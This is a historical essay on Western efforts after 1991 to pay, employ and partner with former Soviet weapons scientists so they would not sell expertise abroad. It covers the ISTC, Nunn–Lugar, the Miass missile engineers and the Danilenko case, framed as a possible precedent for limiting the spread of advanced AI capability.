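# Bringing former rivals into joint projects to stop weapons expertise spreading: Russia after 1991 and the case of AI

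## What the Soviet collapse put at risk

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, it left behind tens of thousands of people who knew how to make nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, or the missiles to carry them. Most worked for a state that could no longer pay them properly. In the following years Western governments and companies paid, hired and partnered with many of these specialists, partly so that they would not work for Iran, North Korea or other states that wanted such weapons. These efforts all relied on inclusion, which means giving a former rival's scientists, firms or state a paid or recognised part in joint work. Much of the American money came through the Nunn–Lugar programs, also called Cooperative Threat Reduction, which from 1991 on helped secure and dismantle Soviet weapons and find other work for the people who had built them. The episode is also a possible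 precedent for artificial intelligence, where similar offers might keep the skill of building the most capable models from spreading among rival states.

### A science system with one paymaster

Soviet science was among the largest research establishments in the world. *Russian Basic Science After Ten Years of Transition and Foreign Support* (Dezhina and Graham, 2002) divides it into three "pyramids". Around 1990 the Academy of Sciences had 210,000 researchers and did most of the fundamental research. The universities had 311,000, who mainly taught. The institutes of the industrial and defence ministries had 1,148,000 and received 80.6 percent of all spending on research and development. About 97 percent of the support for science came from the central budget, and the state gave it in blocks to whole institutes, without competition for grants. Roughly three-quarters of the research complex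 was tied to defence. This arrangement let the leadership concentrate resources on a few priorities, such as the bomb and the space programme, but it left the institutes with almost no other income if the budget failed.

The Soviet state concentrated its nuclear weapons work in ten closed cities, built between the late 1940s and the early 1960s. The authorities removed all mention of such places from maps and documents (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, *Soviet Closed Cities*, 2017), and the cities took their names from post office box numbers in open towns nearby. *Retooling Russia's Nuclear Cities* (Bunn, Bukharin and colleagues, 1998) puts their population at about 730,000, of whom some 130,000 worked in the key nuclear facilities. Double fences enclosed each city and a wide belt of land around it. Armed Interior Ministry guards patrolled the perimeter, the security service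 decided who could enter, and the weapons plants lay inside further, stricter zones. The plutonium works at Krasnoyarsk-26, including its three reactors, sat 600 feet under a mountain so that production could continue after a nuclear war.

| Main work | Cities (present names, as Sokova lists them) |
|---|---|
| Weapons design | Arzamas-16 (Sarov), which also had a warhead plant; Chelyabinsk-70 (Snezhinsk) |
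| Warhead production | Penza-19 (Zarechnyy); Sverdlovsk-45 (Lesnoy); Zlatoust-36 (Trekhgornyy) |
| Plutonium and highly enriched uranium | Krasnoyarsk-26 (Zheleznogorsk); Krasnoyarsk-45 (Zelenogorsk); Tomsk-7 (Seversk); Chelyabinsk-65 (Ozersk); Sverdlovsk-44 (Novouralsk) |

Residents lived well in return for their isolation. Moscow supplied the cities directly, and in The Moscow Times' *Security Falters in Decaying Atomic City*, the mayor of the ordinary town next door recalled that people in Arzamas-16 "used to live like kings compared to us". Arzamas-16 had 80,000 inhabitants, and over a quarter of them were scientists at one institute.

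### The money runs out

State funding for science fell by 75 percent between 1991 and 1994, according to a 2004 lecture by Deborah Yarsike Ball, an analyst at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory in California, which the Kennan Institute summarised in *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?* The budget series in Dezhina and Graham also shows a steep decline. Civilian science fell from 1.03 percent of Russia's gross national product in 1991 to 0.46 percent in 1994, and from 7.4 percent of the federal budget to 2.0 percent. Because the economy was also shrinking, funding fell further in real terms than those shares suggest. Defence research lost its protection too, since demilitarisation was one of the aims of the early reforms. The government freed prices, utility costs rose sharply, and institute directors nearly stopped buying equipment so that they could keep paying staff something.

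Scientific salaries soon ranked tenth among eleven branches of the Russian economy after the Soviet collapse. Even around 2001, when the worst was over, the average researcher earned $60–90 a month, while a grant from a foreign foundation usually brought $200–600.

In the closed cities, wages often did not arrive. Vladimir Nechai, the director of Chelyabinsk-70, killed himself in late 1996. His note reportedly said he was ashamed to face staff who had gone five months without pay. By the spring of 1998, according to an article by Bunn and colleagues, many workers at the main weapons institutes had gone more than seven months without pay, and that July thousands of them went on strike at Arzamas-16. The article is partly advocacy, since three of its five authors sat on a council whose proposals had helped bring about a new American programme for these cities. But The Moscow Times also reported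 late salaries at Arzamas-16, along with an open letter in which scientists there warned President Yeltsin that the city was near collapse.

People stayed in the closed cities partly because most could not afford a flat in an open city, where the jobs were. Laboratory directors, fearing unrest, also avoided layoffs and spread what money they had across the whole staff. At two nuclear weapons institutes in Moscow, where other work was close at hand, two-thirds of the staff reportedly left for better pay. At Arzamas-16 the number of employees fell only from about 25,000 in the 1980s to 20,000 in the mid-1990s, according to the US National Research Council's *Emigration of Scientists and Engineers* (1996). The closed cities thus kept a large number of specialists who had little work and little to live on.

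### Why governments feared for people as well as warheads

Two weeks before the Soviet Union ceased to exist, the U.S. Congress founded the Nunn–Lugar programs in the *Conventional Forces in Europe Treaty Implementation Act of 1991* and allowed the president to move up to $400 million from the defence budget. Congress named three dangers: that the warheads would end up distributed among the successor states in an unsafe or destabilising way, that someone would seize, steal, sell or use them, and that weapons, components or "weapons know-how" would go abroad. The activities that the act authorised were mostly about hardware: destroying weapons, moving and guarding them, and setting up safeguards against their spread. Money for the scientists needed further arrangements. In 1992 the United States, the European Communities, Japan and Russia agreed to set up the International Science and Technology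 Center (ISTC). The National Research Council's *An Assessment of the International Science and Technology Center* (1996) attributes this decision to Western governments' worry that weapons scientists would flee to countries eager for their skills.

Inspectors can count warheads, lock them up and watch crews dismantle them, but they can't do this with a designer's knowledge, which the designer can sell more than once. A state seeking a bomb could steal or buy plans, which are easier to move than people, but plans contain only the explicit part of what a designer knows. *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan 2007) takes the distinction between explicit and tacit knowledge from Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi. Explicit knowledge can be put into words or symbols, and so stored and copied. Tacit knowledge "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly", and people acquire it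 by practice or by working beside someone who has it.

Carrigan's example is Iran, whose engineers had plenty of written information about centrifuges but kept losing machines on start-up. They eventually found that technicians were assembling the parts with bare hands, and that a trace of sweat was enough to unbalance a rotor spinning at 60,000 revolutions a minute or more. Anyone could in principle have written this down, but the Iranians lacked a colleague who already knew that it mattered.

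The Soviet Union had once been in the same position. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the wartime American bomb project, had passed its documents to Moscow, but Soviet scientists still took four years to build their own weapon, slightly longer than the original project. Dennis argues in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* that they had to reinvent the Americans' working practices. The case is not a clean test, because much of that time went into building a nuclear industry, which any country would have needed however skilled its people were. Dennis's other example isolates the effect of skill better. The United States opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore in 1952, and its designers could read everything written at the first, Los Alamos. Their first two tests failed, though they had also picked untried designs. Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge probably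 will not stop a weapons programme, but will make it fail more often at the start, cost more and take longer.

If that is right, a few people can matter a great deal. At the height of the Cold War the United States had only about fifty fully accomplished weapons designers, and its laboratories needed roughly ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into one. The usual estimates for Russia covered a much broader group, with 10,000 to 20,000 scientists, engineers and technicians at the core of research on weapons of mass destruction and another 40,000 to 50,000 with knowledge that might interest a buyer. The National Research Council took these numbers from the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC), which had its own reasons to favor a high count of potential clients.

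Vogel's *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development* uses a former production plant in Kazakhstan to argue that making a militarily useful biological weapon takes more than money, recipes and equipment, because part of the skill lies in the experience of the people who worked there. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Barriers to Bioweapons*, reviewed in the Arms Control Association's *Playing Offense and Defense on Biological Weapons* (2015), found that Soviet leaders kept their biological institutes from sharing that kind of skill with one another in order to protect secrecy. This suggests that a lone emigrant might have carried only a fragment of what a buyer needed, and that the number of specialists is a poor measure of the risk.

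### Leakage, controls and conditions

Expertise leakage is the movement of weapons know-how to a state or group that lacks it. A scientist can emigrate, work remotely or sell designs, and a government can pass knowledge on through an official deal. Carrigan writes that by 2003 Russia had trained hundreds of Iranian scientists and engineers at its reactor sites, while Washington and Moscow were watching for Russians leaving and paid little attention to foreigners coming in. It is hard to say how much of that training was useful for weapons.

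The uncertainty is typical of dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses. A reactor at Krasnoyarsk-26 that made plutonium for bombs also supplied the city's heat and electricity, so it was still producing weapons-grade plutonium in the late 1990s, although the state had stopped paying for it.

Rockets pose the same problem, because a vehicle that can put a satellite into orbit has much in common with a long-range missile. The main international control is the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), a voluntary arrangement dating from April 1987, which has 35 members according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Glance*. Members agree to restrict exports of rockets (including space launchers) and unmanned aircraft that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres, along with related equipment, software and technology. The MTCR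 describes itself as an informal political understanding without legally binding obligations. A 1991 Soviet contract to sell India rocket engines for launching satellites, together with the know-how to make them, tested the regime. The United States objected, and the dispute later contributed to Russia being offered a place in the space station.

Conditionality means making payment or membership depend on the recipient's conduct. The 1991 act is an early example. Before any aid for destroying weapons could flow, the president had to certify that the recipient was committed to six things:

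- spending substantial resources of its own on dismantling the weapons
- forgoing military modernisation beyond legitimate defence needs, and not replacing the destroyed weapons
- keeping material from old warheads out of new ones
- helping the United States to verify the destruction
- complying with arms control agreements
- observing human rights, including the protection of minorities

A recipient had to be committed to the six conditions, so a promise could be enough. None of the conditions required the recipient to keep its specialists or their knowledge at home.

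Another question is additionality, the difference a payment makes compared with what would have happened without it. Suppose a Russian physicist receives a Western grant in 1993 and stays at the institute. The grant prevented leakage if the physicist would otherwise have taken a job in Tehran. If the alternative was selling computers in Moscow, the grant kept a physicist in science, which may be worth doing, but did not affect the spread of weapons. Leaving science for other work at home was much more common than leaving the country. The National Research Council cites emigration of slightly over 2,000 people a year from the whole Russian science sector between 1990 and 1993, and Dezhina and Graham cite an estimate that for every scientist who went abroad, another ten left science for other work inside Russia. The leading destinations for those who emigrated in 1992 and 1993 were Germany,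 Israel and the United States. Crediting a grant with preventing leakage therefore requires evidence that the recipient was one of the few who would otherwise have taken a job like the one in Tehran.

### Three forms of inclusion

Grants to individuals, the ISTC's method, pay weapons specialists to do civilian research, usually at their own institutes. The assumption is that poverty would push these people to sell what they know, and that a modest, steady income removes the motive. The grants looked cheap. Bunn and colleagues put the cost of a senior Russian scientist at around $10,000 a year, while an American expert could cost the U.S. government $250,000 with overheads. The grants work only if they reach the people with dangerous knowledge, who may not be the most distinguished scientists or the best at writing proposals. Those people must be motivated by need rather than ambition, ideology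 or an order from above, and the support has to last until something else replaces it. The recipients must also not take the grant and sell their knowledge anyway, which was a fair worry in a country where, by anecdotal estimates, only about a tenth of researchers worked full time in science.

Membership of a joint project gives a government status, contracts and a say in a venture it values, as Russia gained when it joined the International Space Station. The theory is that a government with something to lose will restrain its own institutes and exporters. This requires a government that can control them, and Russia's control was open to doubt in 1997, when its nuclear complex received only half of its promised budget. The government must also value its place in the project more than the income and friendships that arms exports bring. The other members must be able to detect a breach and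 be willing to suspend a partner over it, but they will probably become less willing as they come to rely on what the partner supplies.

Companies hire and form partnerships with weapons scientists out of self-interest, to get cheap talent or technology that they cannot get at home. By 1998 Intel had a contract with scientists at Arzamas-16 for software related to new computer chips. The idea is that paying customers can support people for longer than any aid budget, and that scientists and their managers then have a reason to stay on good terms with those customers abroad. Sokova, in *Russia's Ten Nuclear Cities*, describes this as the thinking behind the American Nuclear Cities Initiative of 1998. New civilian businesses were meant to let Russia shrink its weapons complex faster and reduce the danger that unpaid specialists would spread what they knew. Bunn and colleagues considered private-sector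 jobs the only long-term answer for most residents of the nuclear cities, and city officials thought they needed about 30,000 such jobs within a few years.

For such projects to work, the specialists' skills must be worth money outside weapons work, investors must be able to enter the fenced sites, and the new jobs must go to the weapons workers themselves and not only to other people living nearby. Dual-use industries also have a problem of their own. A factory that builds space rockets for a Western customer gives its engineers a reason to stay, but it also keeps their missile-building skills in practice.

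## Identifying who might sell weapons knowledge, and to whom

A programme to keep Soviet weapons knowledge at home had to choose whom to pay. Russia was reluctant to hand over a list of its weapons scientists and their skills, mostly for security reasons, so Western officials had to work out for themselves which specialists a foreign buyer would want and how the knowledge might reach that buyer.

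### Which people, and how many

In January 1992, CIA director Robert Gates told the US Senate that nearly one million former Soviet citizens worked on producing nuclear weapons, but that only 1,000 to 2,000 could design them. The Heritage Foundation's *U.S.-Russian Cooperation Can Reduce Nuclear Risks of Soviet Breakup* repeats these figures and adds estimates for other skills.

Ken Alibek gave the largest estimate of the Soviet biological weapons workforce, about 70,000 people, as Jonathan Tucker reports in *Bioweapons from Russia* (Issues in Science and Technology). Alibek was once deputy science director of Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian drug-making organisation that hid much of the programme. Biopreparat employed 40,000 of the 70,000, but only about 9,000 were scientists and engineers. The defence ministry had 15,000 at five institutes, and the agriculture ministry had about 10,000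 working on weapons against crops and livestock. The rest worked for the Academy of Sciences, the health ministry and other bodies. Shalkovskyi's thesis for the US Naval Postgraduate School, *An Analysis of the Brain Drain Phenomenon* (2002), gives 60,000 for biological and 30,000 for chemical weapons. Only about 10,000 of these 90,000 were core specialists with years of work in the laboratories and on the test ranges.

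| Group | Estimate | Given by |
|---|---|---|
| All workers in Soviet nuclear weapons production | nearly 1 million | Gates |
| Nuclear weapons designers | 1,000–2,000 | Gates |
| People experienced in making plutonium or enriching uranium | 3,000–5,000 | Heritage Foundation |
| People with skills useful for ballistic missiles | tens or hundreds of thousands | Heritage Foundation |
| Chemical weapons workers | 30,000 | Shalkovskyi |
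| Biological weapons workers | 60,000–70,000 | Shalkovskyi; Alibek |

The totals differ mainly because they cover different groups of people. A payroll figure includes production and support staff, while a count of designers leaves out almost everyone else a weapons programme needs. In *The Missing Link*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, Zinberg (1995) puts the number of people with nuclear weapons skills at 2,000 to 6,000, and notes that it rises sharply if assembly engineers are included. Some of the figures are also unreliable. Tucker cites a Pentagon adviser, Andrew Weber, as saying that about 300 former Biopreparat scientists had emigrated, while Shalkovskyi cites Weber for about 3,000, so one of the two figures is probably wrong by a factor of ten.

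Designers were the obvious people to watch, but a designer can't build a bomb alone. Moody (1997), in *Safeguarding Nuclear Expertise*, quotes three physicists who estimated in 1976 that even a crude nuclear weapon would take at least six people, each highly skilled in a different technology, so the person a buyer lacked might be a machinist or an explosives specialist. Parachini, Mosher and colleagues (2005), at the RAND Corporation, extended the list to technicians, retirees and administrative staff with access to sensitive information. For example, technicians in the biological programme had learned about virulent strains and the small bombs that would spread them.

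The risk also varied by field. A nuclear designer is of limited use to a state without plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and inspectors can look for those materials. Biological weapons have no comparable bottleneck, because a state can collect virulent strains from nature, and a thief can carry dried anthrax spores in a vial the size of a thumbnail. Lack of expertise is therefore a larger part of the obstacle to a biological programme than to a nuclear one.

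American programmes identified weapons scientists only roughly, as the international relations scholar Sharon Weiner describes in The Diplomat's *Spotting Nuclear Weapons Scientists* (2011). Some programmes asked scientists to complete a short checklist of their weapons skills, but hardly anyone checked the answers. Institutes wanted the equipment and overhead payments that came with a project, and their managers knew that listing more weapons experts improved a proposal's chances. Some projects counted anyone at an institute with a weapons function who was old enough to have worked in Soviet times. Another treated everyone with an advanced biology degree as a potential weapons scientist. Weiner estimates that at least half of the money, and probably more, went to people with no relevant skills.

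### Ways out for the knowledge

Most programmes assumed that a scientist who sold knowledge would do so by moving abroad. Russia still restricted emigration by people who knew state secrets, but according to Moody, the commission that heard their appeals approved more than 90 percent.

Scientists could also stay at home and work for a foreign client. A 1998 Russian article, summarised in the Jamestown Foundation's *Russian Nuclear Expertise Being Sold for "Peanuts"*, described a scientist at the Dubna nuclear research centre who solved problems by e-mail for the Iranian Academy of Sciences, at $300 to $500 each. Zinberg quotes an employee of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, on assignment at Moscow research institutes, who said that foreign trade offices were getting their nuclear work done there "one piece at a time". Reports like these are hard to verify, but the method makes sense for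 a buyer because border guards see nothing and each piece of work can look harmless.

A third way was to sell documents, which a clerk or a guard could do as easily as a scientist. An institute or a ministry could also be the seller, as Russian enterprises were when they helped Iran with missiles. In 1997 UN inspectors in Iraq found a document about negotiations with an official Russian delegation that led to a 1995 deal for a 5,000-litre fermentation vessel. Iraq said it wanted the vessel to make animal feed, but before the 1991 Gulf War it had used a similar plant to produce anthrax and botulinum toxin. Outsiders do not know whether Russia delivered it.

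### The engineers from Miass

The best-documented attempt to hire a whole team began in April 1991, when North Koreans approached Anatoly Rubtsov, a physicist who had worked on Soviet missiles, at a conference in Beijing. They invited him to set up a research institute in North Korea and staff it with Russian engineers, according to *How North Korea Built a Nuclear Arsenal* (Shuster, 2018), which relies on Rubtsov's published accounts.

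By February 1992 Rubtsov was recruiting in Miass, a small city in the Urals and home of the Makeyev Design Bureau, which was responsible for the Soviet navy's submarine-launched missiles and the short-range Scud. He posed as a government official and offered $1,500 to $4,000 a month, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Chronology of North Korea's Missile Trade and Developments*, which draws on contemporary press reports. A Washington Post investigation, republished by IOL, gives the offer as $1,200 a month, still 200 times what some of the engineers earned. The North Koreans picked people from across the bureau's production line, from fuel specialists to nose cone designers, apparently because they wanted a working team more than a few famous names.

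Ten of the recruits went to North Korea in August 1992 to check that the offer was real. On 15 October Russian police stopped 32 engineers at Moscow's Sheremetyevo airport. The authorities kept the group at a rest house near Moscow for two months before the engineers returned to Miass. On 5 November police stopped a second group, bringing the total to 64, though the Post's account suggests that such totals include family members. The authorities also stopped nuclear specialists bound for North Korea, but press reports disagree on when this happened and whether the specialists were leaving from Moscow or Khabarovsk.

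Russia expelled two North Korean diplomats, and Georgy Kunadze, a deputy foreign minister, threatened to suspend relations unless North Korea stopped hiring Russian specialists. North Korea promised to stop. Kunadze later told Shuster that the promises were "mild assurances", and pointed out that scientists who went to North Korea broke no Russian law, so the government could only reason with them. Some scientists did go. According to the Russian article that the Jamestown Foundation summarised, there were eight, and they worked in North Korea for three months before being recalled. In 2017 Yuri Solomonov, a prominent Russian missile designer, also said that Russian scientists had worked on the North Korean programme in the 1990s.

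Sea Launch Investors, an American company founded in 1992, wanted to turn the Makeyev bureau's submarine missiles into satellite launchers that could float upright in the sea and fire from the water. Its founders also hoped to keep the bureau's rocket scientists from working for hostile states. In April 1993 Colin Powell, then chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, told the company that it needed a government review and a formal waiver under the strategic arms treaty. The partners signed an agreement in May anyway, and the venture acquired exclusive rights to the missiles. It never received the waiver, and the project had ended by the spring of 1995.

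South Korean radio reported the airport arrests in December 1992, so the Post's date of August 1993 can't be right. The Independent's *Russia blocks scientists' departure* carried a Russian security official's statement that the group had tried to leave "last October", and the chronology lists a matching Russian news agency report from February 1993. The Post's date puts the arrests at a time when the American project was in trouble, and its account implies that Makeyev's people turned to North Korea because the Americans had let them down. But the arrests came about six months before Powell's warning, and Rubtsov had started recruiting more than a year before the warning, so the obstacles Powell raised did not cause the attempt.

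A venture that paid wages from early 1992 might still have competed with Rubtsov's offer, or a later success might have persuaded some of the engineers who left afterwards to stay. Kyle Gillman, the company's former vice president, believes that quicker Western action would have kept most of the designs in Russia, but he is defending his own project. The venture may also have helped advertise the missiles. It produced brochures for them, and Michael Elleman, a missile expert at the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS) in London, assumes that Makeyev offered at least some of the same concepts to North Korea.

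One of those brochures described the R-27, a squat submarine missile. In June 2016 North Korea successfully tested the Hwasong-10, which has a similar shape and appears to use the same engine. A submarine missile it tested two months later shares some of these features. Elleman thinks there is solid evidence that North Korea obtained R-27 blueprints. Nobody has shown that the engineers from Miass delivered them, and American and South Korean officials acknowledge that the blueprints may have passed through intermediaries.

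A lack of suitable machine tools may explain the delay of more than twenty years. David Wright, a missile expert at the Union of Concerned Scientists, points out that North Korea had only recently acquired tools that were state of the art in the 1990s, so the drawings may have been of little use until then. Grants that kept engineers in Miass through the worst years could not recover drawings that had already left.

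### Iran's offers to biologists

In 1998 The New York Times reported that Iran had offered biologists who once worked on weapons in Russia, Kazakhstan and Moldova as much as $5,000 a month, as Tucker recounts in Issues in Science and Technology. Senior scientists' official pay averaged about $100 a month, and they often did not receive even that. Iranian delegations usually asked about scientific exchanges or trade, and were especially interested in genetic engineering and in microbes that destroy crops. But two Russian scientists said the Iranians had openly asked them to help develop biological weapons.

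Most of those approached refused. Scientists interviewed by the newspaper said that at least five colleagues had gone to Iran. Their account is second-hand, but they had little to gain by inventing it. An Iranian opposition group, which had an obvious interest in the story, also claimed that Iran had hired several Russian weapons scientists, some on one-year contracts. Shalkovskyi, working mostly from published reports, concluded that chemical and biological expertise leaked "to a very limited degree", mainly to Iran and Syria.

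Sometimes a scientist approached a foreign government first. Igor Domaradskij, a former director of the biological weapons institute at Obolensk, wrote in his memoirs that he offered his services to the Chinese embassy in Moscow in March 1992 because he was desperate for work. He apparently never got an answer. An institute could also deal with Iran directly. In 1998, according to the Moscow newspaper Kommersant, the head of a Russian plant disease institute led a delegation to Tehran and gave the Iranians information about using plant diseases to destroy crops.

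### The dispute over Vyacheslav Danilenko

Vyacheslav Danilenko worked for about thirty years at Chelyabinsk-70, one of the two Soviet nuclear weapons design centres, and left in 1989 for a materials institute in Ukraine. In 1995, looking for work, he contacted the Iranian embassy and offered to help Iran make nanodiamonds, tiny synthetic diamonds used for grinding and polishing. Manufacturers can make them by compressing graphite with explosives. An implosion bomb also uses explosives, which must detonate almost simultaneously around a sphere of plutonium or uranium so that the shock wave compresses it evenly.

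The IAEA (2011), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, reported that Iran had run a structured programme of work relevant to a nuclear explosive before the end of 2003, and judged its information credible overall. It also reported "strong indications" that a foreign expert had helped Iran develop a system for setting off high explosives. The agency did not name the expert, but news reports soon identified him as Danilenko, who had been in Iran from 1996 to about 2002 and had lectured on the physics of explosions.

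Danilenko told the broadcaster RFE/RL that he had only taught Iranians to make diamonds and understood "absolutely nothing in nuclear physics". In *IAEA's 'Soviet Nuclear Scientist' Never Worked on Weapons*, the journalist Gareth Porter argued that Danilenko had specialised in diamonds from the start of his career. According to Porter, an unnamed government, probably Israel, had claimed that Danilenko had a weapons background, and the IAEA had accepted this without checking it.

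In *Vyacheslav Danilenko*, Gorwitz disputes Porter's claim that Danilenko worked solely on diamonds. Gorwitz says the diamond research belonged to a group at Chelyabinsk-70 that studied explosions and shock waves, a field essential to weapons design. Danilenko says he worked on diamond synthesis from 1960 to 1963, but he has not said what else he did there. He later published papers on detonation and on sensors that time shock waves. This makes Porter's claim hard to accept, although Gorwitz infers much of Danilenko's role from the group's work. Gorwitz's paper also came from the institute of David Albright, a former inspector who had publicised the case and was thus a party to the dispute.

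It is less clear what Danilenko taught. Albright told RFE/RL that the man who hired him ran the centre in charge of Iran's secret nuclear work and was unlikely to have been interested in diamonds. He also pointed to a 2003 Iranian experiment with an instrument that Danilenko had described in a research paper more than a decade earlier, though the Iranians could have read the paper without meeting him. *Ex-Inspector Rejects IAEA Iran Bomb Test Chamber Claim* (Global Issues, 2011) points out that making diamonds does not require the precise timing that a bomb does. Lessons in making diamonds would therefore not automatically teach someone how to build a bomb. But Danilenko told the IAEA that he could not rule out other uses of his information.

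Either way, a grant programme would not have reached him, because the American programmes dealt only with people still employed at their institutes. He had left his institute two years before the Soviet Union collapsed.

### Whose engine was it?

In 2017 North Korea tested missiles that could reach the United States. Elleman compared launch footage with photographs of Soviet engines and found a match with the RD-250, which the Yuzhmash factory in Dnipro, Ukraine, had once made. He argued that underpaid workers or guards might have stolen engines for criminal dealers, and did not accuse the Ukrainian government. He had some grounds for suspecting the factory. Ukraine had arrested two North Koreans in 2011 for trying to buy copies of Yuzhmash designs, and the factory's workforce shrank to a sixth of its former size between 2014 and 2017, after trade with Russia broke down.

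Yuzhmash denied any connection, and Ukrainian investigators quickly located about a dozen of the engines, nearly all at the factory. Russia held most of the roughly 200 that still existed. Other specialists doubted that anyone had smuggled finished engines into North Korea. Pollack wrote in *How North Korea makes its missiles* that Elleman's analysis and an accompanying New York Times article contained crucial mistakes. The Diplomat's *North Korea's New High-Performance Missile Engines Likely Weren't Made in Russia* (2017) reported that American intelligence thought the engine was a single-chamber variant of the RD-250 and probably not made in Russia or Ukraine. The National Committee on North Korea's *North Korea's Ballistic Missile Program* describes the RD-250 as the third Soviet engine that North Korea had reverse engineered.

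If North Korea built the engine itself, it may have had foreign help. Viktor Moisa, a retired rocket scientist in Dnipro, told Shuster that the North Koreans would need many years to copy it alone. With a Soviet-trained team, he said, "We could do it in a year and a half". This is a guess, and pride in his profession may have influenced it. A union organiser at Yuzhmash said that workers had gone to North Korea, Iran and Pakistan, but a UN panel that looked for such people had identified none. Russia did not answer the panel's request for names.

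### An inflated danger, and what a salary could do about it

People who warned of the danger often stood to gain from doing so. Zinberg quotes an anonymous American reviewer who called the talk of a nuclear brain drain "self-serving misinformation", spread by former Soviet scientists and Westerners who wanted large subsidies. At Arzamas-16, after a protest by staff who had gone two months without pay, the scientific director announced that Iraq had offered $2 billion for a warhead. Nobody substantiated the claim. A Japanese weekly reported that 160 Russian specialists had gone to North Korean laboratories, but the institute that listed this and similar stories warned that they were unconfirmed.

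Emigration figures were just as imprecise. Russia's science ministry estimated that 90,000 scientists left in 1991 alone. But Russian statisticians cited by the National Research Council found that only 67 of 35,000 emigrants from all sectors in the second half of 1992 held a candidate degree, roughly a PhD, and seven held the higher doctorate. In 1997 Moody knew of no confirmed case in the open literature of a Russian nuclear weapons designer helping another country.

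Sellers have good reason to keep quiet, so the lack of confirmed cases is weaker evidence that sales were rare than it looks. But Parachini and colleagues concluded that the number of cases was low, and they attributed this to barriers and disincentives that a simple model of poor sellers and rich buyers leaves out. Tucker mentions one disincentive, which is that few Russians wanted to leave family and friends for an alien country, even for more money. The attempt at Miass was real, but the danger was probably much smaller than the payroll figures suggested.

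Salary grants were best suited to people like the Makeyev engineers, who had jobs at a known institute, needed money and faced an offer that required them to leave home. A leading expert at a Russian defence enterprise blamed low wages for their attempt to leave. The grants did not have to match foreign offers because most specialists preferred to stay, as later surveys found.

A research grant offered less protection against remote work, which a physicist could do in the evening while keeping the grant. Selling a drawing takes one afternoon, and the seller might be a guard, a clerk or a pensioner, who would not receive a research grant.

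Grants to employees could not stop a sale that their director or government had approved, because the engineers would be working on it as part of their jobs. North Korea's solid-fuelled Hwasong-18 missile, which flew successfully in July 2023, may be such a case. CSIS's *The Transfer of a Russian ICBM to North Korea?* concludes that the missile probably came from technical cooperation with Russia.

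## Paying weapons scientists for civilian research

In February 1992, as Anatoly Rubtsov began recruiting missile engineers in Miass, the United States, Germany and Russia proposed an international centre that would pay Soviet weapons scientists to do civilian research at home. Germany had been the first Western country to suggest something similar, in 1991. The European Community soon took Germany's place, Japan joined, and the four parties signed the agreement founding the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) on 27 November 1992, as the National Research Council recounts. Russian police had stopped Rubtsov's recruits at the airport six weeks earlier. Although the ISTC was an emergency programme, it did not open until March 1994, two years after it was proposed.

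### Two years of delay

In *Science in the Pursuit of Peace* (1998), Alessi, the first American on the ISTC's board, and Lehman, its chairman, blame the delay partly on translation. In mid-1992 the agreement had to be translated into every official language of the European Community, and by the time it was ready, President Yeltsin and the Russian parliament were in open conflict. As many as five parliamentary committees took up the agreement. Opponents argued that diplomatic status would let the centre's foreign staff spy without fear of punishment, that its currency privileges invited illegal dealing, that it protected Russian inventions poorly, and that its auditors would have access to highly sensitive sites.

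Yeltsin dissolved the parliament in the autumn of 1993, before it had ratified the agreement. On 27 December the four parties signed a protocol that put the agreement into effect provisionally. The new parliament had still not approved it in 1998, and Russia later left this provisional arrangement.

The founders used the wait to send staff to Moscow, prepare proposals and find offices, which the Ministry of Atomic Energy, the body in charge of the nuclear weapons complex, provided. The board could therefore approve projects for thousands of scientists at its first meeting, but the money took longer to arrive. GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, shows that American-funded projects employed 114 senior weapons scientists in 1994, 333 in 1995 and more than 6,500 in 2000. The total was much larger when junior staff and projects funded by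 other donors were included. The National Research Council found that about 12,500 people had received some salary support by March 1996. But the ISTC paid nobody in 1992 or 1993, when state funding was collapsing and North Korea was hiring.

Some of the privileges that alarmed the parliament also made the centre useful. When a Russian institute won a contract in the mid-1990s, its researchers rarely earned more, because the money went on taxes and months of back pay. Under the ISTC's *Statute* (1994), a project's budget could not include taxes, customs duties or profit, and the institute could claim overheads of no more than 10 percent of direct costs, excluding equipment and travel. The centre paid salaries directly into the scientists' bank accounts. Russia provided the building and support staff and paid for benefits such as health care and housing, which income tax would otherwise have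 helped to fund.

Each donor chose which projects to support and did not have to pay into a common fund. The board decided by consensus, which gave Russia an equal voice on policy, but the recipient states took no part in choosing which projects received money.

### From proposal to bank account

A typical project might have had Arzamas-16 as the lead institute and several others as partners. The team wrote a proposal listing the participants, their specialities and their experience, and submitted it first to an agency of its own government. This clearance protected Russian secrets and also gave Moscow a veto. Smithson's *Toxic Archipelago*, drawing on interviews in Moscow in 1999, found that some proposals passed in a month or two while others waited over a year. Biological institutes also needed screening by Biopreparat, which took two to four months. Four biological institutes under the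 defence ministry never submitted a proposal, so the donors could not reach their scientists.

The next requirement was proof that the applicants had worked on weapons. The United States would pay for a whole project only if weapons scientists made up a minimum share of the team, which was 60 percent when the National Research Council examined the rule in 1996 and half by the time of Smithson's interviews. In theory, this kept the money from going to ordinary researchers. The proof was a certificate from the scientists' own government, which the State Department could not independently check. A government could exaggerate a scientist's weapons work to win a grant, or play it down to hide a weapons programme it was keeping.

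The ISTC registered a proposal only if the institute had agreed to audits. Its staff then helped the team with cost estimates and English, and sent the proposal to the donors, who each reviewed it separately. In the United States, scientists from the national laboratories and elsewhere judged whether the research was worth doing, which guarded against make-work. Officials from several departments looked for military uses and for policy objections, for example that an institute was also working with Iranian scientists in a sensitive field. According to GAO, they rejected a proposal for a rocket that could launch several satellites at once, because the same technology could launch several warheads. Another worry was that a grant might keep a weapons institute running when it would otherwise have cut back its research. Before the board meeting of March 2001, the State Department reviewed 148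 proposals, found that 92 met its criteria, and funded 31.

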